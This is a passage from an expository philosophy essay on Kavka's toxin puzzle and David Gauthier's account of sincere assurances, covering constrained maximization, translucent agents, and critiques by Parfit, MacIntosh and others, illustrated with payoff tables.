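She might hope to be convinced now that returning the help is rational, and to see later that it isn't. Gauthier replies that she cannot arrange this. If she could, her neighbour could presumably realize it, and then even a sincere assurance would get her nothing. The neighbour, unlike the billionaire, cares whether she changes her mind. If people who sincerely intended to return help regularly refused once they had received it, a neighbour who detected the intention with an accuracy of 0.9, and helped whenever he detected it, would get 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the remaining time. He would average 0.1, when he could get 1 by never helping anyone.

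The farmer still seems to have a choice between 2.8 and 1.4, but the toxin argument also rules out 2.8, because she can foresee that she will have no sufficient reason to return the help. She is left with 1.4, and even this depends on her neighbour's mistakes. If he is sure that she is rational and accepts the toxin argument, he will dismiss any sign that she intends to return the help as a misreading. He will stay at home, and she will get 1.

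### When both choose at once

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with an exchange of caps. Bill and Rose each own one cap, in the colour the other would prefer. Each would most like to have both caps and least like to have neither. Suppose they live in different towns and must post their caps on the same day if they send them. Rose's intention to send her cap can help her only if Bill detects it before he decides what to do with his own. If he can't detect it, she does better by keeping her cap.

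Suppose instead that Bill can read Rose with accuracy *r*, and that he sends his cap only if he detects an intention to send hers. If Rose has the intention and carries it out, she gets 3 when he reads her correctly and 0 when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is 3*r*. If she never has the intention and keeps her cap, she can expect 5 − 4*r*, as the farmer can. Having the intention gives her a higher expected payoff when *r* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent, which is a little higher than the farmer's threshold of two thirds. Rose's threshold is higher because she sends her cap before she finds out that Bill misread her, whereas the farmer can see that her neighbour hasn't come and stay at home herself.

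Rose also has the farmer's problem with carrying out the intention. Once Bill has read her, keeping her cap gives her 5 instead of 3 if he is sending his, and 1 instead of 0 if he isn't. She doesn't know which he is doing, but keeping the cap is better either way, so the toxin argument applies to her as it does to the farmer.

Suppose Rose can also read Bill's intentions, and each intends to do whatever the other does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes for players whose intentions are fully visible, they could carry out these intentions either by both cooperating or by both defecting, and the intentions do not determine which will happen.

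### How a promise differs from the billionaire's offer

The billionaire's contract bars Kavka's character from binding herself with a promise to someone who would never release her from it. The farmer is under no such contract, and her neighbour has no motive to release her from a promise to help, since he wants his corn harvested. If her promise would give her a sufficient reason to help him, the toxin story doesn't show that she can't intend to keep it. Gauthier sets this possibility aside by writing about assurances rather than promises, because he wants to discuss rationality without relying on morality.

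Hume thought that resolving to do something creates no new motive to do it, and that a promise would create none either if it merely expressed a resolution. He even claimed that without social conventions, people who could perceive each other's thoughts would be unable to make promises. If he is right, a perfect brain scanner would not be enough to get the two farmers to cooperate. On his account, a promise works because the speaker, by using a conventional form of words, accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if she breaks it. He adds that a moral sentiment in favour of keeping promises develops later and becomes a second obligation. Moving to Florida protects the farmer from the penalty, but she may well still feel the moral sentiment there.

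Hume also held that someone who makes a promise while secretly planning to break it is still bound by her words. But under the billionaire's offer, only a person's intention at midnight counts, whatever she says. Levy considers and rejects an argument that an intention to drink the toxin is like a promise to oneself and so gives a reason to drink. He could be right even if promises to other people give reasons, because the farmer could release herself from a promise to herself but not from one to her neighbour.

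Even without a promise, the neighbour seems to have a claim on the farmer that the billionaire does not have on his guest. The billionaire told his guest in advance that she need not drink the toxin, so she does him no wrong by keeping his money without drinking. The neighbour gave up a day's work because he believed the farmer's assurance. If she refuses to help him, he gets 0, less than the 1 he would have had if he had ignored her. If she helps, he gets 3. Helping as she said she would therefore benefits someone, while drinking the toxin benefits nobody.

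A defender of the toxin argument can reply that the payoffs already include whatever the farmer feels about wronging her neighbour. But this only settles what she wants to do. To conclude that she has no sufficient reason to help him, we must also assume that his claim on her gives her no sufficient reason unless she cares about it. Many moral philosophers would deny this. If they are right, she has sufficient reason to help him however she feels, and a rational person in her place could intend to do so. The toxin puzzle doesn't raise this issue, because the person offered the money doesn't owe it to anyone to drink the toxin.

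The toxin argument carries over best to a farmer who is leaving for good, makes no promise, and has only reasons that come from her own preferences. I think it is much less convincing about ordinary promises between neighbours. If someone who has made such a promise is asked why she is in her neighbour's field, she can answer "Because I told him I would", which gives a reason in a way that "Because I intended to" usually does not.

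### Penalties that change the game

An enforceable penalty would solve the farmer's problem without any appeal to morality. Suppose that before the harvest she leaves a deposit with a lawyer, and that she loses it if her neighbour helps her and she does not help him. If the deposit is worth *f* to her, refusing gives her 5 − *f* instead of 5, so she prefers to return the help whenever *f* is greater than 2. She can foresee having this ordinary reason to help, so she can sincerely intend to help. Her neighbour expects to get 3 by helping her and 1 by staying at home, so he helps. Both get 3, and she recovers her deposit. If there were only a 50 percent chance that the lawyer would enforce the agreement, the deposit would have to be worth more than 4.

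The deposit resembles the forfeit agreement that the billionaire's contract rules out. The neighbour has no reason to forbid the deposit, since he wants her to help and does not care why she does it.

Thomas Hobbes proposed that a sovereign punish anyone in a society who fails to cooperate. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, describes this as an external solution to the prisoner's dilemma, because the sovereign changes the payoffs. The paper also claims that in practice such solutions leave people in an assurance game, in which each player likes mutual cooperation best and cooperating alone least. (The game's name is unrelated to Gauthier's assurances.) A citizen has reason to fear the sovereign only if enough other people will too, since otherwise the sovereign will have no real authority.

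A penalty can produce this game between Rose and Bill. Suppose anyone who keeps a cap after receiving the other's must pay a fine worth 3. Keeping both caps is then worth 2, less than the 3 from a fair exchange, but Rose still does better keeping her cap if Bill keeps his. Let *q* be the probability that Bill sends his cap. Sending hers gives Rose 3*q* on average, and keeping it gives her 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so she should send it only if *q* is greater than one half. The farmers do not need this kind of confidence in each other, because a neighbour who knows about the deposit can predict that she will return his help, and she does not have to decide until he has given it.

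Gauthier calls changing the payoffs a "dodge". He admits it may be possible in practice, but expects it will almost always cost more than a simple, sincere assurance. For example, a farmer who paid the lawyer a fee worth 0.5 would end up with 2.5 instead of 3. Gauthier also thinks the dodge avoids the real issue, which is whether a farmer without a deposit could have sufficient reason to return the help. He argues that she could.

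## Gauthier's first answer: a disposition to cooperate

Gauthier argued in a 1975 article that people must act morally in order to act rationally, and he developed the argument most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), eight years before *Assure and Threaten*. The book defends morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. This looks contradictory if being rational just means pursuing one's interest as effectively as possible. Gauthier's solution is that an agent should first ask which disposition would be best for her to have, given how other people will treat someone who has it. She should then act on that disposition, even when another act would serve her interest better.

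If Gauthier is right, the farmer will have sufficient reason to return her neighbour's help, contrary to the toxin argument. Helping him gives her 3 when she could have 5, but it expresses a disposition to cooperate. Without that disposition, he would not have helped her and she would have had 1. She can foresee that she will have this reason, so she can intend to help.

### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

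A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the best expected consequences from that moment on. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would give her a higher payoff. Gauthier adds that she cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if everyone defected. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, her expected payoff from cooperating is 3 times the probability that the other player cooperates, and her payoff if both defect is 1. She therefore cooperates only if that probability is above one third.

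She also cooperates only on reasonably fair terms. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier's argument for having a cooperative disposition does not depend on his particular account of fairness.

Against a partner who is going to cooperate anyway, a constrained maximizer gets 3 and a straightforward maximizer gets 5. McClennen explains that the constrained maximizer gains from her opportunities to choose, not from the choices she makes, because people let her into arrangements that exclude the straightforward maximizer. He contrasts this with a game in which both players announce their choices and can revise them after seeing each other's. Once neither wants to change, a referee carries out the choices. Nobody can defect alone in that game, so a straightforward maximizer would cooperate too, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates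 without a referee.

### Transparent and opaque agents

A disposition, like an intention, can win other people's cooperation only if they can detect it. They can always detect it in transparent agents and never in what Gauthier calls opaque ones. If everyone were opaque, a straightforward maximizer would do better than someone disposed to cooperate, since nobody would know to exclude her.

Gauthier compares two arguments about transparent agents. In the first, half of the people an agent meets will cooperate, whatever her disposition. She can then expect 3 on average as a straightforward maximizer (5 half the time and 1 the other half), but only 2 as a constrained maximizer (3 half the time and 1 the other half). Gauthier rejects this argument for straightforward maximization because transparent people would treat her differently depending on her disposition. In the second argument, half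 of the people she meets are constrained maximizers. If she is a straightforward maximizer, everyone will defect against her and she will get 1. If she is a constrained maximizer, she can still expect 2.

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Jordan Howard Sobel criticizes the wording of the argument Gauthier accepts, and thinks the argument Gauthier rejects can be repaired so that it keeps nearly all its force. Even as stated here, the argument for constrained maximization depends on the agent's chance of meeting another constrained maximizer. If everyone else is a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 whichever disposition she has.

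### The condition for translucent agents

Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Let *r* now be the share of constrained maximizers in the population rather than the reading accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the probability that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer he meets. In all other encounters, both players defect.

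A constrained maximizer starts from the 1 point she would get from mutual defection. She gains 2 points when she and another constrained maximizer recognize each other, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits her. Her expected payoff is 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 4 points whenever he exploits someone, so he can expect 1 + 4*rq*. Constrained maximization pays more when

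*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

Gauthier states the condition for any prisoner's dilemma. He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0, with mutual defection worth *u* and mutual cooperation worth *v*. The condition is then

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*v* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/(*r*(*v* − *u*)).

The first term compares what a straightforward maximizer gains by exploiting someone with what two people gain by cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of being exploited, which is greater when constrained maximizers are rare. Dividing the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5 gives *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.6, which reduces the general condition to the simpler one above.

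The last two columns of this table use the original payoffs and assumed values of 0.8 for *p* and 0.2 for *q*, a ratio of 4.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The disposition therefore benefits people only if they are fairly good at recognizing each other, and they have to be much better at it where constrained maximizers are rare.

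Someone might also learn to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to defect. Derek Parfit raised this possibility, and Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to succeed. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) says that Gauthier later gave up this reply and claimed that the advantages of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the disadvantages overall. Parfit asks how sincerity would benefit someone who could get away with insincerity. He thinks Gauthier's argument needs the earlier assumption that people are too translucent to do so.

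### One newcomer or two rational players

Gauthier's calculation assumes that when two constrained maximizers fail to recognize each other, both defect. But if only one recognizes the other, she will cooperate while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, revises the model to include this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, the revision can help Gauthier. If each constrained maximizer independently recognizes the other 90 percent of the time, they mismatch in 18 percent of their encounters. They average 2.5 points each in those encounters, more than the 1 they would get if both defected.

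Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. She can treat *r* as a fact about the people around her. But if she meets another rational actor who is also choosing a disposition, she has to work out what he will choose while he tries to work out what she will choose.

The calculation below, which is not Franssen's, illustrates the difficulty. It gives the expected payoffs for two such actors when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, with the row player's payoff first.

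| | The other is constrained | The other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **She is constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **She is straightforward** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Each player should choose whichever disposition the other will choose, constrained or straightforward maximization. The choice of dispositions is thus an assurance game, like the one that a fine creates between Rose and Bill. This is an improvement on the prisoner's dilemma, and on these figures a player should choose constraint if the chance that the other will do so is even a little over 20 percent. But a player can't infer that the chance is that high from the other's rationality, because it is also stable for both to choose straightforward maximization. Franssen concludes that two rational actors will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

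### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Suppose that the farmer is a newcomer among excellent judges of character, so that she clearly benefits from a disposition to cooperate. Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that its benefits make it rational for her to act on it.

He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and regularly threatens to set it off, hoping to make the other his slave. Her best option is to protect her freedom by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and she does so. But one day, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse, and so to die, because she had good reason to acquire the disposition.

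Gauthier later required that she still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition saved her life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has benefited her overall, so on Gauthier's revised view she should still refuse the coconut, even though she would soon be free if she handed it over.

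Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interests. But Parfit points out that Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises. Trustworthiness benefits people while they negotiate an agreement, but it may no longer benefit them when the time comes to keep it. For example, the farmer who is about to leave for Florida is no longer negotiating on the day she owes her neighbour help, and she would be better off without the disposition.

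Parfit takes another example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and so immune to threats. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was sensible, but burning the manuscripts does him no good, since the robber already knows that threats won't work. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it results from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

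Gauthier argued, in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, that acts necessary to a rational policy cannot themselves be irrational. Parfit answers that the policy needs only the disposition or the intention, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. The farmer's help is such a side effect, since her neighbour has already done his work by the time she gives it. She may be able to get his help only by becoming someone who will return it, but a package can be worth accepting even if part of it is bad.

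### Believing that cooperation is rational

Gauthier also claimed that someone who thought nuclear retaliation irrational could not intend to retaliate. This claim is very close to the main premise of the toxin argument. He concluded that people would do better to accept his theory, because they could then form useful intentions just by deciding to.

Parfit sees two problems with this. First, people cannot easily come to believe a theory just because believing it would benefit them. Kavka's character has the same trouble when someone offers her a million dollars to believe that the vial contains lemonade. Second, a useful belief may be false. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and he accepts that those beliefs could be false. Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's original argument, which started from the standard theory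 of self-interest and claimed that, under that theory, people should adopt Gauthier's theory instead. Kagan objects that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since they conflict, and if the standard theory is false, what follows from it is no evidence for Gauthier's.

Even if these objections show that Gauthier's theory is false, a farmer who sincerely believed it would expect to have sufficient reason to return the help, so she could intend to return it. The toxin argument would then apply only to people who reject the theory. Parfit allows that believing the theory might be in people's interests, but he says that Gauthier would then have defended only a useful illusion.

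### When to drop the disposition

Duncan MacIntosh raises a problem of timing in *Preference's Progress* (1991). Gauthier approves an act if it comes from a disposition that the agent benefits from adopting. Before the harvest, the farmer benefits from being a constrained maximizer, because her neighbour will then help in her field. Once her own corn is in, the disposition gains her nothing more and commits her to a day's work in his field. She would now benefit from becoming a straightforward maximizer, so by his own standard Gauthier seems to have to approve of her refusing to help. If her neighbour foresees this, he will not help her.

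Gauthier could reply that a disposition the farmer was going to drop would never have persuaded her neighbour, so the profitable disposition must be one that she will keep. MacIntosh accepts that an irrevocable disposition would bring the neighbour to her field. But she should drop the disposition if she can, and if she can't, it forces her to help him without making it rational for her to do so.

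In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), MacIntosh distinguishes whether it is rational to give a credible guarantee of cooperation from whether it is rational to honour it. Gauthier agrees that an agent can rationally intend only what it would be rational to do. If refusing to cooperate is rational by his standard when the time comes, the agent cannot rationally intend to cooperate in the first place. This is much the same as the toxin argument, but MacIntosh reaches it from Gauthier's own account of rational action.

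Gauthier could specify that only the disposition that was advantageous *before* the other player chose makes an act rational. MacIntosh recognizes that this rule would make clear what to do, but he thinks a rational agent should follow the disposition that suits her present circumstances. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to give the earlier moment priority. He offers one in his 1994 theory by comparing whole courses of action, though in 2013 MacIntosh criticized that theory too.

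### Commitment and the rules of the game

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that Gauthier tacitly assumes that agents can commit themselves. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players can only cooperate or defect. If they can first bind themselves to a visible disposition, they are playing a larger game, and standard game theory can explain why doing so might benefit them. It does not follow that cooperating is rational for players who cannot bind themselves. The farmer cannot, because she is still free to go home after her neighbour has helped her.

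Critics also accuse Gauthier of contradicting the logic of game theory. Robert Sugden, who cites Binmore as an example, thinks this charge is mistaken. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, he takes a player's payoffs to represent her preferences in decisions that involve no other rational agent. The payoffs do not determine by definition what she would choose in a game, so Gauthier can claim without contradiction that rational players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But Sugden's defence shows only that the claim is coherent, and Gauthier still has to explain how the farmer commits herself.

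Sugden suggests reading constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning, in which players ask what *we* should do. His example is two footballers who must coordinate a pass without speaking. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 percent if both go right, and none otherwise. A player who asks only what *he* should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to go right, because his teammate needs the same kind of reason before going right himself. If they ask what they should do together, the answer is clearly to go right. The farmer and her neighbour could likewise agree that they should help each other. But the farmer would rather not do her part even if her neighbour does his, whereas each footballer wants to do his part if the other does. She therefore needs a further reason to keep thinking as a member of the team once her corn is in.

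*Translucent Players* (2016) models cooperation without commitment. Each player believes, to some degree, that if she switches from cooperating to defecting, the other will notice and defect too. If she is sure that he will cooperate unless he notices a switch, cooperating gives her 3. If she also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he would notice, defecting gives her an expected 2.6, so even a straightforward maximizer would cooperate. This could explain cooperation between Rose and Bill if each could still react before posting a cap. It doesn't apply to the farmer, whose neighbour can't take back the work he has already done.

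### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks the way to make cooperation rational is to change one's preferences. If the farmer came to prefer exchanging help to receiving it for nothing, she would return her neighbour's help as a straightforward maximizer, because she would then want to. Her old preferences give her a reason to make the change, since it would raise her payoff, as measured by those preferences, from 1 to 3. Once she has changed, she has no reason to change back, because that would lead her to refuse the help she now wants to give. This is an advantage over Gauthier's disposition, because with that disposition she would still want what she could get by dropping it.

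These preferences would be enough in the harvest case, where the farmer sees what her neighbour has done before she acts, but not for Rose and Bill, who choose in secret. If each wants to cooperate only provided the other does, neither has a reason to begin. MacIntosh calls this the circularity problem and credits it to Richmond Campbell. Wanting to cooperate with everyone would solve it but invite exploitation. MacIntosh therefore proposes more selective preferences. The agent's strongest preference is to defect against likely defectors and anyone whose behaviour does not depend on hers. Her next is for mutual cooperation with people who have similar preferences.

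He takes this to show that classical rationality can support cooperation if people can change their preferences when doing so benefits them. He defends the possibility of such a change, but it is open to the same doubt as choosing to believe Gauthier's theory. The farmer can see that it would be useful to enjoy helping her neighbour, but that does not make her enjoy it. If she did change, she and her neighbour would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

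## Gauthier's second answer: reasons taken from a whole course of action

In his 1994 article, Gauthier turns from dispositions to the courses of action a person can choose. The farmer who is leaving for Florida can give her neighbour a sincere assurance and honour it, or give no assurance and harvest alone. Gauthier ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers, but with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first course is worth 3 to her and the second is worth 1. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it is not a course she can choose. Gauthier proposes that when the time comes, she has sufficient reason to help her neighbour, because helping him is part of the best course she could have chosen.

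An opponent might grant that this is a reason to help but insist that saving a day's work is a better reason not to. Gauthier replies that if it is better, the farmer can foresee this and so can't give the assurance. The opponent might then suggest that completing the course matters more before the harvest but saving the work matters more after it. Gauthier accepts that the strength of reasons can change over time. But if the farmer already knows that saving the work will be the stronger reason on the day she chooses, she can't sincerely say that she will help.

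These replies show what the farmer has to believe to give the assurance, but not that the belief is true. An opponent can accept that the belief would be useful and still think it is false.

### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and gives the example of a man who takes a drug to defeat a robber. Gauthier discusses an opponent who he says might be Parfit. This opponent thinks it is irrational for the farmer to return her neighbour's help, but that she would do well to convince herself that it is rational, if she can, because she could then give a sincere assurance and gain from it.

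This differs from ordinary advice to use rules of thumb. Someone in a hurry may choose better by following a simple rule, because she is likely to make mistakes if she tries to work out every consequence. But the farmer who harvests alone has made no mistakes, and on the opponent's view she loses her neighbour's help because she reasons correctly.

Gauthier thinks this view is appealing because of a supposed parallel between action and belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, and good methods of inquiry tend to lead to the truth. So it makes sense to call a badly supported belief useful but irrational. The opponent treats acts the same way, with success in place of truth, and holds that good deliberation aims at successful acts. An act is successful, in Gauthier's sense, if at the time of acting it is part of a life that goes as well as possible for the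 agent.

Gauthier rejects the parallel. The farmer aims for her life to go well, and her way of deliberating affects her life through both the acts it leads her to choose and the acts it makes possible. If it supports honouring assurances, she can give them and get help. Gauthier therefore judges ways of deliberating by all their effects, and counts an act as rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. The act can then be rational even though the agent knows something else would now be better for her.

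Gauthier argues that his opponent's account of reasons is self-defeating, since people who follow it correctly do worse by their own aims, and that a better account is available. He does not accuse his opponent of inconsistency. Someone might answer that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in the farmer's position, just as it may be the best a poor liar can do. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit a person's options as being a poor liar does. The farmer can still help her neighbour, and would if she had sufficient reason.

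This argument is inconclusive. If the neighbour helped only people who were bad at arithmetic, people who were good at it would lose their harvests, but nobody would revise arithmetic for that reason. Gauthier has to say that practical rationality is different because its only standard is the agent's aim. His opponent can agree and still judge each act separately by that aim.

### The test for honouring an assurance

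Gauthier introduces intentional compatibility to say when an earlier commitment should restrict a later choice. An act is intentionally compatible with a person's earlier acts if she could have done each of them intentionally while meaning to do this one. He gives the example of buying a plane ticket to Boston. The buyer would not have bought it without meaning to use it, but she could have, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. The farmer, however, could not have given a sincere assurance while meaning to refuse her neighbour, so refusing him is incompatible with having given it.

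Gauthier rejects the simple rule of always choosing the best act compatible with one's earlier acts, because people make foolish promises. He imagines promising to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, having forgotten an important interview that he needs the time to prepare for. If his absence would only slightly inconvenience the other person, he thinks he clearly should break the promise.

He next considers requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational. This would release him from the foolish promise, but it would also release other people too easily. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object when he should have known that its owner would take $50. Once he has the object, he realizes his offer was irrational. If the owner can neither make him pay nor damage his reputation, this rule would allow him to keep the money. But an owner who expected buyers to reason this way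 would be foolish to deal with them, so a sale that both sides wanted would not take place.

The test that Gauthier settles on compares two expectations at the time of acting:

- how well her life will go if she does the best act that is compatible with her earlier acts
- how well it would have gone if she had never done anything that might restrict her choice in this way

If the first is at least as good as the second, she should do the best act compatible with her commitment. Otherwise, her commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

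The second expectation leaves out every commitment of this kind, including better ones she might have made. This explains why the buyer has to pay. If the object is worth $120 to him, paying $100 leaves him $20 ahead, while making no offer would have gained him nothing. It doesn't matter that offering $50 would have left him $70 ahead. In the harvest case, the farmer gets 3 by honouring her assurance and would have got 1 by giving none, so she should help, although refusing would now give her 5.

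Someone whose commitment has proved foolish may still have an ordinary reason to keep it. Gauthier imagines offering $100 on a whim and regretting it almost immediately. If the damage to his reputation from breaking his word would be worse than losing the money, he should pay, because paying is then the best thing he can do.

The test also affects how the farmer can think about her choice. Gauthier holds that she can't give a sincere assurance while planning to reconsider refusing later and to refuse if that looks best. Such a plan would be a conditional intention to refuse, even if she were quite sure that refusing would not look best. So when the day comes, and the test supports her commitment, she should choose only among acts compatible with it.

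Gauthier calls the test a first approximation, and a referee raised a problem for it. Suppose the farmer waits a day for her neighbour because of their arrangement, and hail destroys part of her crop, a loss worth 3 points. Helping him would now leave her with 0, whereas she would have had 1 if she had given no assurance, so by the test she may refuse. Yet the neighbour did what she wanted, and his help was worth more to her than she would lose by helping him. Gauthier thinks he can solve this by bringing in policies, but he leaves the details for another occasion.

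### Drinking the toxin

By the same test, the person in the toxin story should drink. If she has received the million and now drinks, she will be ill for a day but still better off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier says that Kavka and the many others who think drinking is irrational are "quite wrong".

Gauthier supports this with a comparison. Suppose that just before midnight someone could strap the agent to a couch and put a tube in her mouth, with a timed lock that would release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of her intention, and she had no more comfortable device, the million would surely be worth a miserable night as well as a day of illness. Deciding to drink would earn her the same million without the miserable night, so Gauthier argues that deciding to drink must be rational too.

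Gauthier's opponent agrees that it would be good to make up her mind to drink, if she could, but still thinks drinking is irrational. Strapping her to the couch doesn't settle this, because she would then have no choice to make in the morning. Gauthier answers that her position leaves her having to outwit her own rationality, and says he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

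The test suits Kavka's perfect scanner better than Gauthier's own donor, who can make mistakes. Suppose the donor fails to recognize a sincere intention one time in ten, and the agent can check her bank account before eight. If the money isn't there, drinking would leave her worse off than if she had never intended to drink, so by the test she should not drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can intend only to drink *if she has been paid*, and it is unclear whether the donor would pay for that. The farmer avoids this difficulty because her intention was conditional from the start.

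Gauthier returned to the puzzle in a 1998 chapter, "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle", apparently without changing his verdict. Levy lists the chapter among the defences of drinking, and cites it for the claim that intending to drink and then drinking is better than not intending to drink. In a passage Levy quotes, Gauthier distinguishes intentions from beliefs. He says it may seem plausible that someone who would benefit from an intention, despite the drawbacks of carrying it out, has reason to form it and, if all goes as expected, to carry it out. But he thinks the benefits of a belief don't bear on whether it is true, so they don't give her a reason to adopt it.

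### When the assurance may turn out badly

Gauthier's test faces a problem when the farmer doesn't know in advance how much she will lose by keeping her word. Gauthier describes a version of the harvest case in which this depends on chance, for example on the weather. The probability of good luck is 0.8, and she learns whether her luck is good or bad before deciding whether to return her neighbour's help.

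| | She gets | Her neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|
| He helps, her luck is good, and she helps him | 8 | 10 |
| He helps, her luck is bad, and she helps him | 0 | 10 |
| He helps and she refuses, whatever her luck | 10 | 0 |
| He does not help | 5 | 9 |

If she gives an assurance and always honours it, she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4. Without an assurance she gets 5, so giving one seems rational. But if her luck is bad, honouring the assurance would give her 0, less than the 5 she would have had without giving it. By the test, she should then refuse to help. She can foresee this possibility when she speaks to her neighbour, so the only assurance she can sincerely give is that she will help him if her luck is good. With that assurance, he can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, from helping her. He gets 9 by staying at home, so he does not help her.

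The neighbour would accept the conditional assurance if the chance of good luck were above 90 percent. The farmer would expect to gain from giving an unconditional assurance if that chance were above 62.5 percent. If the chance is between these figures, an unconditional assurance would improve both farmers' prospects, but the farmer can't sincerely give it.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with a similar risk. The first player will make it 80 percent likely that he cooperates, provided the second player makes it certain that she will cooperate even if he defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the commitment gives her an expected 2.4 points, compared with 1 without it. But if he defects, carrying it out gives her 0, so Gauthier's test rules it out.

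Gauthier had earlier defended a view that would allow such commitments. On that view, someone deciding whether to honour an assurance asks only whether it was rational to give it, based on what she knew at the time. The unlucky farmer would therefore help. Gauthier now objects that she would be ignoring her later discovery that giving the assurance has made her life go worse. When the exchange goes as planned, she makes no such discovery, because her neighbour gives her the help she hoped for.

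MacIntosh is not convinced that this difference matters so much. The farmer gives up 2 points by helping in the original harvest case and 10 in the unlucky case. MacIntosh suggests that in cases like the first, unlike the second, she has the consolation of being better off than if she had given no assurance. But he asks why a rational agent should care about this consolation when choosing between a safe option and one with a higher expected value. He makes this point about threats, but it applies equally to the farmer, who has to settle for 5 when an unconditional assurance would give her an expected 6.4.

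### Policies

Gauthier tries to recover some of these lost opportunities by letting the farmer adopt a policy. She can intend to give and honour assurances of a certain kind whenever they offer her good prospects, instead of deciding about each one separately. Breaking one of them would then violate the policy as well as the assurance. Gauthier's test is now whether she is better off keeping to the policy than she would have been with no such policy, counting both past and expected benefits.

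Suppose, for illustration, that she expects to make ten exchanges like the risky one, each with a different person who will not hear how she treated the others. Honouring all her assurances would give her an expected total of 64, and harvesting alone each time would give her 50. If the first six exchanges go well and her luck is bad in the seventh, she has 48 points so far, gets 0 for helping this time, and can expect 19.2 from the last three. Her expected total is 67.2, so by the test she should help, although in this exchange alone she would have done better without an assurance.

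But if only six of the first nine exchanges go well and her luck is bad in the tenth, helping would leave her with a total of 48, compared with 50 without the policy. By the test, she should now refuse. Gauthier accepts such limits. He holds that a rational person can't sincerely adopt a policy that might require her to take a loss greater than everything the policy has gained or may still gain for her.

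The repair also depends on the farmer having other exchanges to count. If she has never given an assurance before and is about to leave for Florida, she has no other gains to set against this loss. It is also unclear why gains from earlier exchanges should give her a reason to help this neighbour, since she will keep them even if she refuses. A critic who doubts that help received last week gives her a reason to work today will be even less persuaded by help that other people gave her years ago.

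Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in a person's life. Some profitable assurances therefore remain impossible to give, and he presents his account as only a beginning. This concession weakens his case against the opponent, whose account he rejected as self-defeating. In a footnote he allows that his own account may only minimize the self-defeating effects of changes in perspective over time.

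### Whether a rational course makes its parts rational

Levy explains that showing that drinking the toxin is rational requires a backward-looking reason, one based on something that happened before the act. He considers two ways to supply such a reason.

One option is to treat the intention to drink as a promise to oneself. Levy notes that Gauthier never explicitly argues for this, although his talk of honouring assurances may suggest it. Levy denies that such a promise would create a moral obligation, because the person made it only to get rich and breaking it would hurt neither herself nor anyone else. He thinks it borders on nonsense to say that she owes obedience to a past self who already has what it wanted. At most she has a practical obligation based on her overall interests, and not drinking now serves those interests better.

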